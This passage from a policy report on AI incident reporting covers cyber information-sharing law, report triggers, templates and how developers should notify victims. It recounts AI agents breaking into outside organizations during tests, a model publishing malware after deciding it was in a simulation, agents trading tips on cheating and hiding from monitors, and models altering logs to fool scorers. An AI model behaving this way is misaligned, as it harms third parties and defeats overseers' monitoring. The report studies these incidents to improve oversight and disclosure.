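The information that the Act probably covers is mostly what a victim needs to secure its systems. Coverage is doubtful for the information other developers need to avoid repeating the failure. The Act therefore suits notices to affected organizations better than exchanges of lessons among developers. A developer may still share the doubtful items if no other law or contract forbids it, but without the Act's protection. Its lawyer might split a warning into two documents, one for the technical findings and one for the explanation, so that a dispute over the explanation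 does not affect the findings.

Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says there is a good argument that the definitions cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should add terms for threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. The developer is the victim of a distillation attack, and an update that covered only attacks on developers would not resolve any of the doubtful items in the table.

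### The record of Automated Indicator Sharing

The Act also required the Department of Homeland Security to build a system that accepts indicators from companies and passes them on in real time. That system, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), opened in 2016 and is free to join. Participants sign an agreement and connect a server that automatically receives indicators and can also send them. The agency CISA runs the program, and the department's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) reviews it about every two years. The office's most recent review, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), gives figures for the whole period.

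| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | – |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 |

The early growth hid how few participants contributed, a problem other sharing groups have also had. In 2018, only 3% of those receiving indicators from AIS uploaded any, according to SC Magazine. DHS OIG (2020) found that participation and volume had increased but that the agency had made limited progress on quality, mainly because there were so few contributors.

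Two years later, DHS OIG (2022) reported further growth in 2019 and 2020, but its main complaint was still limited progress on quality. Most indicators lacked the context to help users decide what to do about them, which the inspector general attributed to the system's limited functions, too few staff and outside factors, according to Defense One (2022).

By 2022 AIS had lost more than half of its participants, and the volume of indicators had fallen by 93% in two years. Much of the drop in volume came from one federal partner, which stopped sharing after supplying about nine million items. In a 2024 report, the inspector general also blamed the agency for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. The Record reported that the agency could not fully account for the program's funding.

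Most of the recovery in 2024 came from one company, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March and passes on data from its own customers. It supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants and 83% of the one for federal agencies. Without this company, the total would have been about 1.5 million. The total adds the collections together, so it probably counts many items twice. AIS cost about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 per participant in 2024.

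Participants may value the service more than these figures suggest. Those the inspector general interviewed said it was useful and helped protect their systems. But only ten of the 135 participants asked for feedback replied, none of them federal, and people who like a service are probably more willing to talk about it. Agency officials said participants had more trouble picking out the indicators relevant to their sector than handling the volume. In response to earlier complaints about quality, a version of AIS introduced in March 2022 gives each indicator a score so that participants can filter out likely false alarms.

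The Act's legal protections were in force from 2016 to 2024, while participation tripled and then fell by two thirds, so changes in legal risk can't explain much of the rise or the fall. Recruitment, the usefulness of the data and the decisions of one or two large contributors explain them better. Legal protection may have been necessary for companies to join, but it did not get most of them to contribute.

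The Act made AIS possible, but it also protects companies that share directly with each other or through an ISAC, and nobody counts that sharing in the same way. AIS has also mainly distributed indicators from government agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service, so it is a poor measure of how openly companies share with one another.

### What happened when the law lapsed

The industry's case for the Act relies mostly on experience. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September (2026)*, an article by the law firm Wiley Rein, credits the Act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted US telecommunications networks. It quotes an FBI official who said that the bureau could not have contained the intruders without the companies that invited its technical teams in. The remark is evidence that cooperation helped, but it does not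 mention the Act. The companies might have called the FBI even without the Act, given how serious the intrusion was.

The Act has lapsed twice, and those lapses should provide better evidence. Congress let it expire on September 30, 2025, and revived it on November 12 in the bill that ended a government shutdown. That extension ran out on January 30, 2026. The president signed a new one on February 3, which Wiley Rein describes as retroactive to the original expiry.

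The Congressional Research Service warned that private exchange of threat information, and even the market for some cybersecurity services, "may collapse" without the Act. But the law firm Morrison Foerster advised in *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* (2025) that companies could lawfully continue to share, though with more legal risk, and should involve their lawyers and record their reasons.

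Sharing does not appear to have collapsed. In October 2026, after a year of lapses and short extensions, Daniel had not seen "too much change", although the uncertainty might have discouraged some organizations from starting to share or sharing more. Daniel wants Congress to renew the Act, so he has no obvious reason to play down the damage. But this is one person's impression, and the members of the Cyber Threat Alliance had already committed to sharing.

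The lapses are weak evidence about whether the Act causes companies to share. Companies that already had contracts, software connections and personal contacts could keep sharing for six weeks without making a new decision. Many probably expected Congress to renew the law, perhaps retroactively, and anything they had shared before the expiry stayed protected under the U.S. Code. Their lawyers could still cite the 2014 antitrust statement. If sharing had fallen, the cause would also have been unclear, because the first lapse coincided with the shutdown and Daniel had noticed fewer alerts from CISA over the year, which he attributed to staff and budget cuts.

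The lapses suggest that established sharing relationships can survive a short gap in legal protection, but they do not show that companies would have formed those relationships without protection. AI developers are mostly still at the stage of forming them, so Daniel's point about organizations that hesitated to begin sharing is more relevant to them than the finding that existing members continued.

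### The stronger shield in CIRCIA

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires certain companies to report serious cyber incidents and ransom payments to the agency CISA within fixed deadlines. Like CISA 2015, it bars lawsuits over the act of reporting. It goes further by also barring anyone from obtaining the report through discovery or using it as evidence in a court or regulatory proceeding. The same protection covers drafts and other documents that a company creates solely to prepare the report.

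CIRCIA's protection of reports would remove one of the fears that lead lawyers to keep accounts of an incident vague. A company could tell the agency plainly that its staff had ignored an alert, and a plaintiff could not read the admission to a jury. The plaintiff could still try to prove its case with the alert, the staff's messages about it and any investigation the company would have done anyway. Capital One, for example, would have gained little, because customers wanted the Mandiant report, which also served the bank's own purposes.

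CIRCIA also covers only companies in critical infrastructure sectors that meet a definition in the agency's rules, so it may not reach every AI developer or every organization that an AI agent affects. The law excludes events that put a system in imminent danger without actually compromising it, which leaves out many near misses. CISA 2015, by contrast, can cover a vulnerability before anyone has exploited it.

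CIRCIA reports also go only to the government. A developer that copied its report into an email to the affected organization could not safely assume that the email had the same protection, because the developer would have written the text for another purpose as well. The Congressional Research Service describes the two laws as complementary. CIRCIA requires occasional reports to the government after incidents happen, while the other law supports continual sharing in every direction to prevent them. Neither law strongly protects a developer that candidly explains an incident to the affected organization.

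| | CISA 2015 | CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | No | Yes, for covered companies |
| Who may receive the information with protection? | Companies and government bodies | The agency CISA |
| Can a plaintiff use the shared document? | Probably | No |
| Can a plaintiff use the underlying logs? | Yes | Yes |
| Can a victim sue over the incident? | Yes | Yes |

### Renewal and the December 11 deadline

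CISA 2015 is in force until December 11, 2026, a date Congress set in a stopgap funding bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Banks, utilities and other industries want lawmakers to extend the protections through 2035 as part of the annual defense bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Three dozen business groups have signed the request. They cite threats from AI as a reason to hurry (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

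The main obstacle to a long renewal is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law. Paul will support one only with an amendment that would stop the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. According to Roll Call, Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the statute with the agency CISA, whose past efforts to influence online moderation angered Paul. The dispute has little to do with whether the law improves information sharing. Peters has sponsored two bills that would extend the Act through fiscal 2035, and a House committee unanimously approved another in 2025, but neither chamber has voted on a long renewal.

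One of Peters' bills would extend the Act unchanged. For nine more years, companies would know that the Act covers sharing hostnames and software flaws but would remain unsure whether it covers training history and test settings. Daniel would prefer a medium-term renewal that gives Congress time to update the definitions for AI.

If the Act lapses again on December 11, information companies shared before then will stay protected, but information they share afterward will be protected only if Congress later renews the Act retroactively. A developer that discovers on December 12 that its agents have broken into another company would have to decide what to tell the victim without knowing whether that information will be protected.

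## Deciding what to report and when

Even with full legal protection, a developer's staff would need to know which events to report, how soon and in how much detail. The arrangement needs a trigger, a condition that obliges a member to report. The trigger could be harm to an outsider, an agent breaching a boundary, or a previously unseen capability.

### Harm, boundaries and capabilities

| Event | Harm to an outsider | Breach of a boundary | New capability |
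|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team sees an agent on the internet without permission, late May | Missed | Caught | Unclear |
| OpenAI's agents take over an internal server, June 26 to July 5 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 11 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Claude models break into three organizations during tests | Caught, once someone searched the logs | Caught, once someone searched the logs | Missed |
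| Kimi K3 reaches the internet during a test | Missed | Caught | Unclear |
| Attackers use Claude against about thirty organizations, 2025 | Caught | Caught, if misuse by customers counts | Caught |

A boundary trigger would have called for a report on the late-May warning at OpenAI, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

A harm trigger is the easiest to agree on, since few people would dispute that a break-in is worth reporting, but it works only if the developer knows about the harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for passing AI incidents to an international body and applies them to ten cases. It concludes that rules requiring confirmed harm fail when a developer can see the dangerous event but not its consequences, which happen on someone else's systems. It recommends escalating a few kinds of event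 immediately, including a developer's loss of control over a model, just as countries must notify the World Health Organization of a single case of smallpox. The researchers applied their own criteria to cases they had chosen, so the exercise tests the logic of the rules, not whether companies would follow them.

A trigger based on new capabilities would have missed the incidents at Anthropic because, by Anthropic's account, the models used only basic techniques. Such a trigger is also hard to apply, because staff have to judge what counts as new and their employer may consider the answer a trade secret. Information about a new capability that has not led to a breach is better suited to slower exchange among developers. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share three categories of information, one of which is "capabilities of concern", such as offensive hacking and autonomy.

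Crossing a boundary is therefore the best main trigger for a report. A rule could require a report whenever an agent reaches a system, account or network that the developer did not intend it to reach, whether or not anyone knows of harm. The rule has to refer to what the developer intended because the models in Anthropic's tests had no working barrier to break.

### Near misses, tests and cases of doubt

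This rule would cover many near misses and could produce too many reports. The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad definitions bury important reports. OpenAI found that its agents increasingly probed network settings and searched for hidden files during one training run, and separate reports on every such attempt would be too many to read usefully. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats the type of incident and how far the risk has materialized as separate choices, and an arrangement can use both. For example, developers could report successful breaches individually and summarize failed attempts each month.

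Small events also need to be counted together. EU rules for the financial sector require firms to combine technology incidents that have the same root cause, and Gomez and colleagues borrow the idea. The alerts at OpenAI in May, June and July all involved Artifactory. If staff had recorded each one under the server's name, whoever handled the second or third would have found the earlier ones.

A rule limited to deployed products would have missed every break-in of 2026, because they all happened during tests. Some existing rules have similar gaps. Sidhu and colleagues note that California's definition excludes deceptive behavior in an evaluation designed to provoke it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that European reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the breach. Even Gomez and colleagues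 assume that escalation becomes a question once a model is in production use.

Developers run many tests specifically to provoke bad behavior, such as an attack on a simulated company, so it makes sense to exempt tests from reporting. But the exemption should apply only while the test stays contained. If the model reaches a real company, the developer should have to report the incident.

The trigger for a report should describe something an engineer can see in a log, and the developer should report any case that remains in doubt. Under a vaguely worded trigger, the on-call staff at OpenAI who let the test continue on June 27 might also have decided there was nothing to report. For example, an engineer could have four hours to establish that the agent stayed within its limits. If they couldn't, a duty officer from outside the team running the test would send a notice. This would produce some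 false alarms, but the developer could withdraw those notices.

An outsider should also be able to start the process. If a victim sends a developer a matching request and the developer finds the indicators in its logs, the developer should have to send the victim a first notice, even if its own monitoring raised no alarm.

### A report in three stages

| Stage | Deadline | Content | What recipients can do with it |
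|---|---|---|---|
| First notice | Within hours | Indicators, systems touched, whether the activity has stopped, a contact who answers on weekends | Search their logs and replace credentials |
| Technical account | Within days | Timeline, what the agent read or changed, corrections to the first notice | Repair the damage and look for more |
| Causal account | Within weeks | Model, safeguards in force, test configuration, missed warnings | Change their own tests and monitoring |

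The time limit for the first notice should run from when staff have reason to suspect that an agent reached an outside system, not from when they can prove it. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its models' probable role on the day it found the evidence, but took another 37 days to explain the cause. If the rules had required the first notice to be complete, OpenAI would have had a reason to wait until late August to send it. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that if a company is expected to know the root cause by the deadline for reporting to a government, it will either send an unreliable report or struggle to send one at all.

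Early notices will contain mistakes. Hugging Face's first notice, on July 16, reported access to some internal datasets and credentials while the company was still assessing the effect on customers. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company later corrected how long the campaign had lasted. Fortune (2026) reported that it also "quietly updated" its account to say that the cloud platform Modal had not been hacked. A Modal customer who had read only the earlier version might have spent days looking for a breach that never happened. Senders should therefore number each version of a report and send corrections to everyone who received the original.

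Stopping at the first notice would leave out what other developers most need to learn, such as why the agents went to Hugging Face. They did so partly because OpenAI had given them tasks that may have been impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Other developers can check their own tests for tasks that no model has solved. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 24, AI executives were already asking for this kind of explanation, including how the model had rationalized its behavior.

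The explanation of what caused the incident must also include which safeguards were running. OpenAI afterward measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. The model's tendency to do so could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Without this information, a reader could badly overestimate the danger from the public product or underestimate the danger inside the laboratory.

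### What the published templates leave out

The best-known general template comes from the OECD. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduces 88 possible criteria from four existing frameworks to 29. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's role, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and the type of harm. The date and the names of the system and its developer are optional, so a valid report could leave a victim not knowing whose agent was involved or when. Making these optional suits a public database that accepts reports from anyone, since many submitters won't know them. Perset and colleagues also say additional guidelines may help with collecting information about causes from people with privileged access.

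The AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published by the agency CISA in January 2025, is closer to what a first notice needs. It is a voluntary guide for companies and government agencies, and its checklist includes how the activity was detected, which systems it affected and what technical indicators it left. But the playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident in terms of danger to the AI system, to systems that it enables or creates, and to the information on them. This definition poorly fits a case where an AI agent breaks into an unrelated company. The playbook also has no dedicated field for the safeguards a developer had switched off, the configuration of a test or the warnings the developer's staff had missed.

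Academic proposals cover causes more fully. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides them into the system's design and training, the context in which it worked, and errors in how it observed, understood, decided or acted. In Anthropic's tests, for example, the open internet connection was part of the context, and the model's belief that real companies were simulated was an error of understanding. According to the paper, public databases rarely contain the logs needed to tell such causes apart, because they rely on news stories and voluntary submissions.

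Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to list what a report on an agent should record. They separate the autonomy an agent could have had from the autonomy it exercised, and the tools available to it from those it used. The OECD form covers only the maximum level of autonomy. They also want a record of who delegated each task and under whose identity the agent acted. Their list is mainly for cases where someone attacks an agent, though they say it could also help describe incidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. They leave open which fields should be mandatory.

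| Field | Perset and colleagues | Ezell and colleagues | Pustozerova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators that others can search for | No | Only within logs | Only within logs |
| Exact model version | Optional | Yes | Not listed separately |
| What the agent did with its tools | Free text only | Full details on request | Yes |
| The model's reasoning | No | Redacted, with the rest on request | Yes |
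| Safeguards in force | No | Partly | Partly |
| Test configuration | No | Partly | Partly |
| Warnings that staff missed | No | No | No |

None of the three has a field for missed warnings. A template could include questions about whether any person or monitoring tool had detected similar behavior before, when, and what happened next. Specific questions are harder to avoid than a general request for lessons learned.

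Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that standardized reports should avoid narrative and use broad categories, so that readers cannot identify the people or companies involved. This works for statistics, but an explanation of what caused an incident would lose most of its value without narrative. A sharing arrangement can collect both the categories and the narrative, and give the narrative to fewer people.

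These fields also depend on logs that still exist and that the agent could not alter. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's default was to store users' inputs and outputs for 30 days. If Anthropic had kept its test records for only that long, it could not have found the April incidents in July. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that agents may tamper with logs to hide what they did. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to fool the automated scorer. However, none of the attempts it observed to alter records of tool use changed the logs that its scorers and monitors saw. A report should say whether the agent could write to the logs it is based on.

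### Details too dangerous to circulate

A full account of an agentic incident may describe an unpatched flaw, a working attack or a way to give another model the same capability. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence a company should keep from the part it should disclose. Their list includes the authentication tokens an agent used. These belong in a secure log, but a report that included them in full could give a reader access to someone's systems.

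The details of an unpatched flaw should go first to the supplier that can fix it. OpenAI promptly reported the first Artifactory flaw to its supplier, JFrog, and later worked with JFrog to reproduce the problems and check the patches. But OpenAI's agents soon reached the internet again through a different flaw in the same product. Other companies running Artifactory could have used a warning before either patch was ready, for example to limit what AI agents could reach through it. Such a warning need only name the product and a protective step. Even that much helps attackers know where to look, so the warning should go first to organizations that run the product. The supplier and the developer can agree on a date for publishing the rest.

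Most recipients of a report on a working attack need to know how to detect it, not how to repeat it, but the affected organization may need every command that the agent ran on its machines. The OECD form has an open field for steps to reproduce an incident. If the incident were a break-in, those steps would be dangerous in a public database.

Capabilities are harder to report because the most interested readers are competitors. A developer can describe what the model did, under what conditions and with how much computing power, but leave out how it trained the model. Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as evaluations, safeguards and incident response. This limit is sensible but hard to enforce when the same engineers work both on safety and on making models more capable.

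Ezell and colleagues offer a workable form of tiered access. The incident report contains the model version, basic information about the tools and redacted logs. The developer keeps the complete logs and training records for investigators who request them, and in serious cases lets investigators work with the model on the developer's premises. Anthropic planned something similar in July. It promised to publish a lightly redacted transcript of the package-registry incident and withheld the other transcripts to protect the organizations involved, while discussing access to all the transcripts with METR.

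Tiers also help with another danger Pustozerova and colleagues raise, that someone might attack a company to force it to file a report containing its secrets. But a developer could misuse tiers to withhold an embarrassing fact by calling it hazardous. The body running the channel should therefore see a short description of everything a developer withholds, with the reason and a date for reviewing the decision.

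### A worked example

The report below covers the malicious package that a Claude model published on PyPI, which Anthropic identified on Friday, July 24. It shows where each of the facts Anthropic published on July 30 would go, though Anthropic may not have known all of them that Friday.

| Stage | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| First notice, July 24 | Event | An AI agent under test published malware on a public package registry |
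| | Indicators | The package's name and file hash, the account that published it, the address where it sent data |
| | Systems touched | PyPI, 15 systems that ran the package, further infrastructure at one security company |
| | Status | PyPI removed the package after about an hour; the developer has stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations |
| | Not yet known | Who owns the other 14 systems |
| | Contact | A named person available over the weekend |
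| Technical account, by July 31 | Damage | The package took credentials from the security company's scanner, and the model used them to go further |
| | Route out of the test | An open internet connection in an outside vendor's environment |
| | Withheld | The package's code, except from PyPI and the affected organizations; full credentials from everyone |
| Causal account, by late August | Model | Claude Mythos 5 |
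| | Safeguards in force | Safety training, but not the usual classifiers and monitoring |
| | Test configuration | The instructions said there was no internet access and set no limits on where to search |
| | Model's reasoning | It recognized that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation |
| | Missed checks | Neither company fully checked the connection beforehand, watched the logs live or reviewed the transcripts thoroughly enough |
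| | Still unanswered | What each company thought it had agreed about internet access, and whether anyone noticed PyPI removing the package |

Anthropic published most of this within six days, including much of its explanation of the cause, so explaining a simple cause may not take weeks. A staged report would have helped most on the first evening. The security company could have started replacing its credentials on Friday instead of Monday, and PyPI could have started looking for the owners of the other systems.

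The template puts the vendor's open connection in the technical account, but in this case it should have gone into the first notice, because Irregular also ran tests for Meta, which had the same problem. If a cause may still be putting other organizations at risk, the developer should report it as soon as it knows, even if the template assigns it to a later stage.

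## Telling the organizations that were affected

A prompt first notice helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, a government agency. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by August 12, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI emailed the agency on September 10, at 2:42 a.m. Australian time.

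The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw it almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, and began checking the reported flaw on Monday. The agency had a 24-hour operations center, but the email had not gone there. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about it nine days after it arrived. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but the agency did not ask for details until September 22, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

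OpenAI sent the notice 84 days after the break-in and 29 days after it had documented the event. It said it had wanted to send a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized and offered to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents.

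### Working out whom to tell

A developer first has to search its own records to find which organizations were affected. OpenAI's review covers about 50 petabytes of records, uses roughly 7,000 high-end processors and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). AI systems pick out possible cases for human investigators to examine. By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations and expected to notify more. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes of troubling behavior, most of which were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

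The records contain network addresses and account names, which don't always identify an organization. If an address belongs to a cloud platform, the platform may be the only one that knows which customer was using it. The developer can ask the platform to forward a sealed notice to the customer, so the platform doesn't have to reveal who the customer is.

With this many cases, the developer also needs to prioritize. OpenAI starts with cases in which its models may have bypassed security controls, disrupted an online service or otherwise harmed someone's website, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). It also notifies an organization when it can't tell whether the information a model read was meant to be public. This is sensible, because the organization can easily answer that question. But the developer has to ask it clearly in the notice,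 or the recipient may start an expensive investigation into a page it published on purpose.

Developers need a lighter method for telling organizations about failed attempts. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one. Any server on the internet is scanned all day, so if a developer sent thousands of emails about scans, recipients would learn to ignore the next email. The developer could instead let organizations look up whether their own addresses were targeted. Have I Been Pwned, a free service that tracks stolen passwords, lets the owner of a domain search for affected accounts after proving control of the domain. Requiring the same proof here would stop outsiders from finding out who had been targeted.

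### Reaching someone who will act

Research suggests that security notices help, but that many recipients do nothing. For *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Durumeric and colleagues emailed operators whose servers still had a serious flaw weeks after its announcement. The patching rate was 39.5% in the first group they contacted and 26.8% in a second group they had not yet told. For *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018), Stock and colleagues sent notices about more than 24,000 domains. Spam filters stopped some of the emails, and many recipients distrusted the rest. The researchers also tried telephone calls and social media, which were not clearly better.

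Notices worked better when the sender already had a relationship with the recipient. *Remedying Web Hijacking* (Li, Ho and colleagues, 2016) examined more than 760,000 cases in which attackers had taken over websites. Messaging site owners directly, through a Google service they had registered with, raised the chance of a cleanup by more than 50% and shortened infections by at least 62%. Owners who register are probably more attentive, so the messages may not explain the whole improvement.

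These studies tested bulk warnings from strangers about flaws or infections. A call from the company whose agent broke in should get more attention, if the recipient believes it. But an unexpected email from a famous AI company about a security emergency looks a lot like a scam, so the notice should include a reference number that the recipient can check by calling the developer's published phone number. It should not ask anyone to open an attachment or log in.

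The developer should contact the affected organization through several routes at once. Many organizations publish a security contact in a file on their website called security.txt. The developer can also call the main switchboard, the national cybersecurity agency and the victim's ISAC, if it has one. A notice should count as delivered only when a person with authority over the affected system has confirmed receiving it. If nobody confirms within, say, four hours, the developer should try the next contact. Under this rule, OpenAI would have been calling Canberra by early morning on September 10.

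### What the first message has to tell a victim

OpenAI's email to Services Australia contained much of what the agency needed. It named an affected page, described what the model had read, and disclosed that the model had created a small test file on the server. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence of access to patient records or credentials. But the email presented the event largely as a vulnerability, and the agency's staff began by checking whether the vulnerability was real, which is the normal response to a public tip about a flaw. After a break-in, they would also want to save their logs and look for an intruder immediately.

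The first sentence should therefore state that the developer's agent entered the organization's system, and when. The staged report already calls for indicators, the systems touched, the current status and a contact, but a victim needs a few more things.

| What to add | Why the victim needs it |
|---|---|
| Everything the agent created, changed or left behind | An unexplained test file looks like a back door |
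| Where the agent sent data or credentials | Copies may still be online somewhere else |
| Which records the developer searched | "No evidence" means little if the search was narrow |
| Which of the victim's logs to save | Many systems delete logs after a few weeks |
| When the next update will come | Staff can decide what to do before then |

The developer should notify the victim without waiting to fill in every row. "We do not yet know" is a useful entry, because the victim then knows to check for itself.

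### Putting the two halves together

A developer that sees only its agent's actions and a victim that sees only the damage can each misjudge the event. Hugging Face recognized that AI agents had carried out the intrusion but assumed that an attacker was using them. OpenAI would probably have thought the stolen credentials still worked if Hugging Face had not said that it had already replaced two of them. The Record noticed that the companies' first public accounts also gave materially different explanations of how the agents got in. OpenAI emphasized stolen credentials and an unknown flaw, while Hugging Face emphasized a malicious dataset. These turned out to be parts of the same intrusion.

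Hugging Face's first notice mentioned only some internal datasets and credentials. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* later stated that the agent had run code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and stolen credentials for services including Hugging Face's private network and its messaging platform. Hugging Face may have known some of this in July without publishing it. But a victim with only its own logs could easily miss the theft of a credential that the agent never used on the victim's systems.

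The developer can also misjudge the harm if it relies only on its own logs. They may show that an agent downloaded a file but not whether the file contained medical records or sample data. A record that a command succeeded also doesn't prove that the change it made is still in place. So the developer should describe what its logs show and let the affected organization assess the harm, or the two should assess it together.

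The developer should give the victim the complete record of the agent's actions against its systems, in chronological order with times in UTC. The developer can remove other victims' data and details of unrelated tests. The record should include any passages of the model's written reasoning that explain where data went or what the agent planned to do next, since these could save the victim days of guessing.

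Both sides have to preserve evidence before they clean up. OpenAI preserved the files its agents had stored in an account on an outside service before removing the public copies, and it found Hugging Face's credentials among them. If it had deleted everything, it might have missed the connection to Hugging Face. If an agent has copied a hospital's private data to a public site, the developer should also find the copies and ask the site to take them down, because the hospital may not know the site exists.

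Some victims will want the developer's engineers to help with the repair, and Anthropic said it was working with the two organizations it had reached. Others will reasonably not want the company whose agent broke in to enter their network again. They should be able to get the same help from an outside firm.

### Bystanders

Agents also affected people who were never their targets. The malicious package in Anthropic's test ran on 15 systems, none of which the model had chosen. In another Anthropic test, the fictional target company happened to share its name with a real website.

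Another bystander was DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, where AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to exchange tips on cheating and hiding from monitors (Fortune, 2026). Moderators began deleting the pages in June. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site. On September 5, a day after researchers published their findings, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

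Fortune (2026) reported that researchers also found nearly 30 edits by agents on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. At Vanderbilt University, agents requested a single campus news page tens of thousands of times, which wrote a user's access key into a public log. The developer should warn both the university and the owner of the key.

OpenAI calls such posts "agent spam". They do far less harm than a break-in at a hospital, but a volunteer may spend several evenings cleaning up after a company with billions in revenue. The developer should send the site's owner a list of the edits and offer to remove them, but should not change anything without permission. If it can't identify the bystanders, it can ask an intermediary such as PyPI to forward a notice, and publish indicators so that people can check whether they were affected.

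### The matching request

A victim that discovers an intrusion before the developer does usually doesn't know whose model was responsible. In July, Hugging Face could have sent every developer a matching request to search for the same traces, without guessing which one to accuse.

| Part of the request | What Hugging Face might have sent |
|---|---|
| Indicators | The hostname of the unknown server, the outside storage account, fingerprints of stolen credentials |
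| Period | July 9 to 14, in UTC |
| Origin of each indicator | Its own system logs |
| Proof of identity | A code that it publishes on its own domain |
| Limits on use | For finding the source, with no wider sharing |
| Contact | A named responder available over the weekend |

The request doesn't need to describe the damage or name customers, and it should leave out indicators that match almost everything. Thousands of unrelated agents may use the same public screenshot service, so its address would produce many false matches. A stolen credential is much better evidence because it is long, random and unlikely to appear anywhere by accident.

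A victim can ask about a credential without revealing it by sending a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the credential. Each developer hashes the credentials in its own logs and looks for a match. A developer that never had the credential can't recover it from the hash. Hashing doesn't hide ordinary internet addresses, because the older and still common kind has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and a computer can quickly hash all of them to find the match.

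Developers have to prepare their logs in advance. A model-assisted search of 50 petabytes takes weeks, but looking up an exact hostname can take seconds if the developer already keeps an index of the hostnames, accounts and credentials that its agents have used. The index would be a valuable target for thieves, so it should store credentials only as hashes.

Any organization should be able to send a request about a system it controls. A small organization could ask its national cybersecurity agency, an ISAC or a forensic firm to send one on its behalf. Police who want to identify a customer should use their normal legal powers, so that the channel doesn't become a way around them.

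Without limits on requests, competitors could use them to learn about each other's tests, and plaintiffs could use them to look for evidence. An attacker could pose as a victim to learn whether a developer had noticed the misuse. Requiring proof of identity stops the easiest of these abuses. Developers should also reject requests that cover long periods or contain indicators with no link to the sender's systems. Senders need a way to appeal a rejection, since a developer that wanted to hide an incident could reject an honest request as abuse.

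| What the developer finds | What it tells the victim |
|---|---|
| A match in its own tests | That its agent was responsible, followed by a full first notice |
| A match in a customer's activity | That its model was involved, when, and what it did to the victim's systems |
| No match | Which records it searched, and for which dates |
| Records it cannot search yet | Why, and when it will answer |

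In the second case, the developer can suspend the customer's account and preserve the evidence without naming the customer, who may be a victim of account theft. The third answer, "no", also depends on what the developer reviewed. Anthropic's July review covered only cybersecurity evaluations, so a "no" based on it would not have ruled out an ordinary training run. Even if every developer correctly answers no, someone may have run a downloaded model on their own machines.

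One working day is a reasonable deadline for the first answer. After comparing credentials, OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection in less than a working day.

### Models that refused to help the victim

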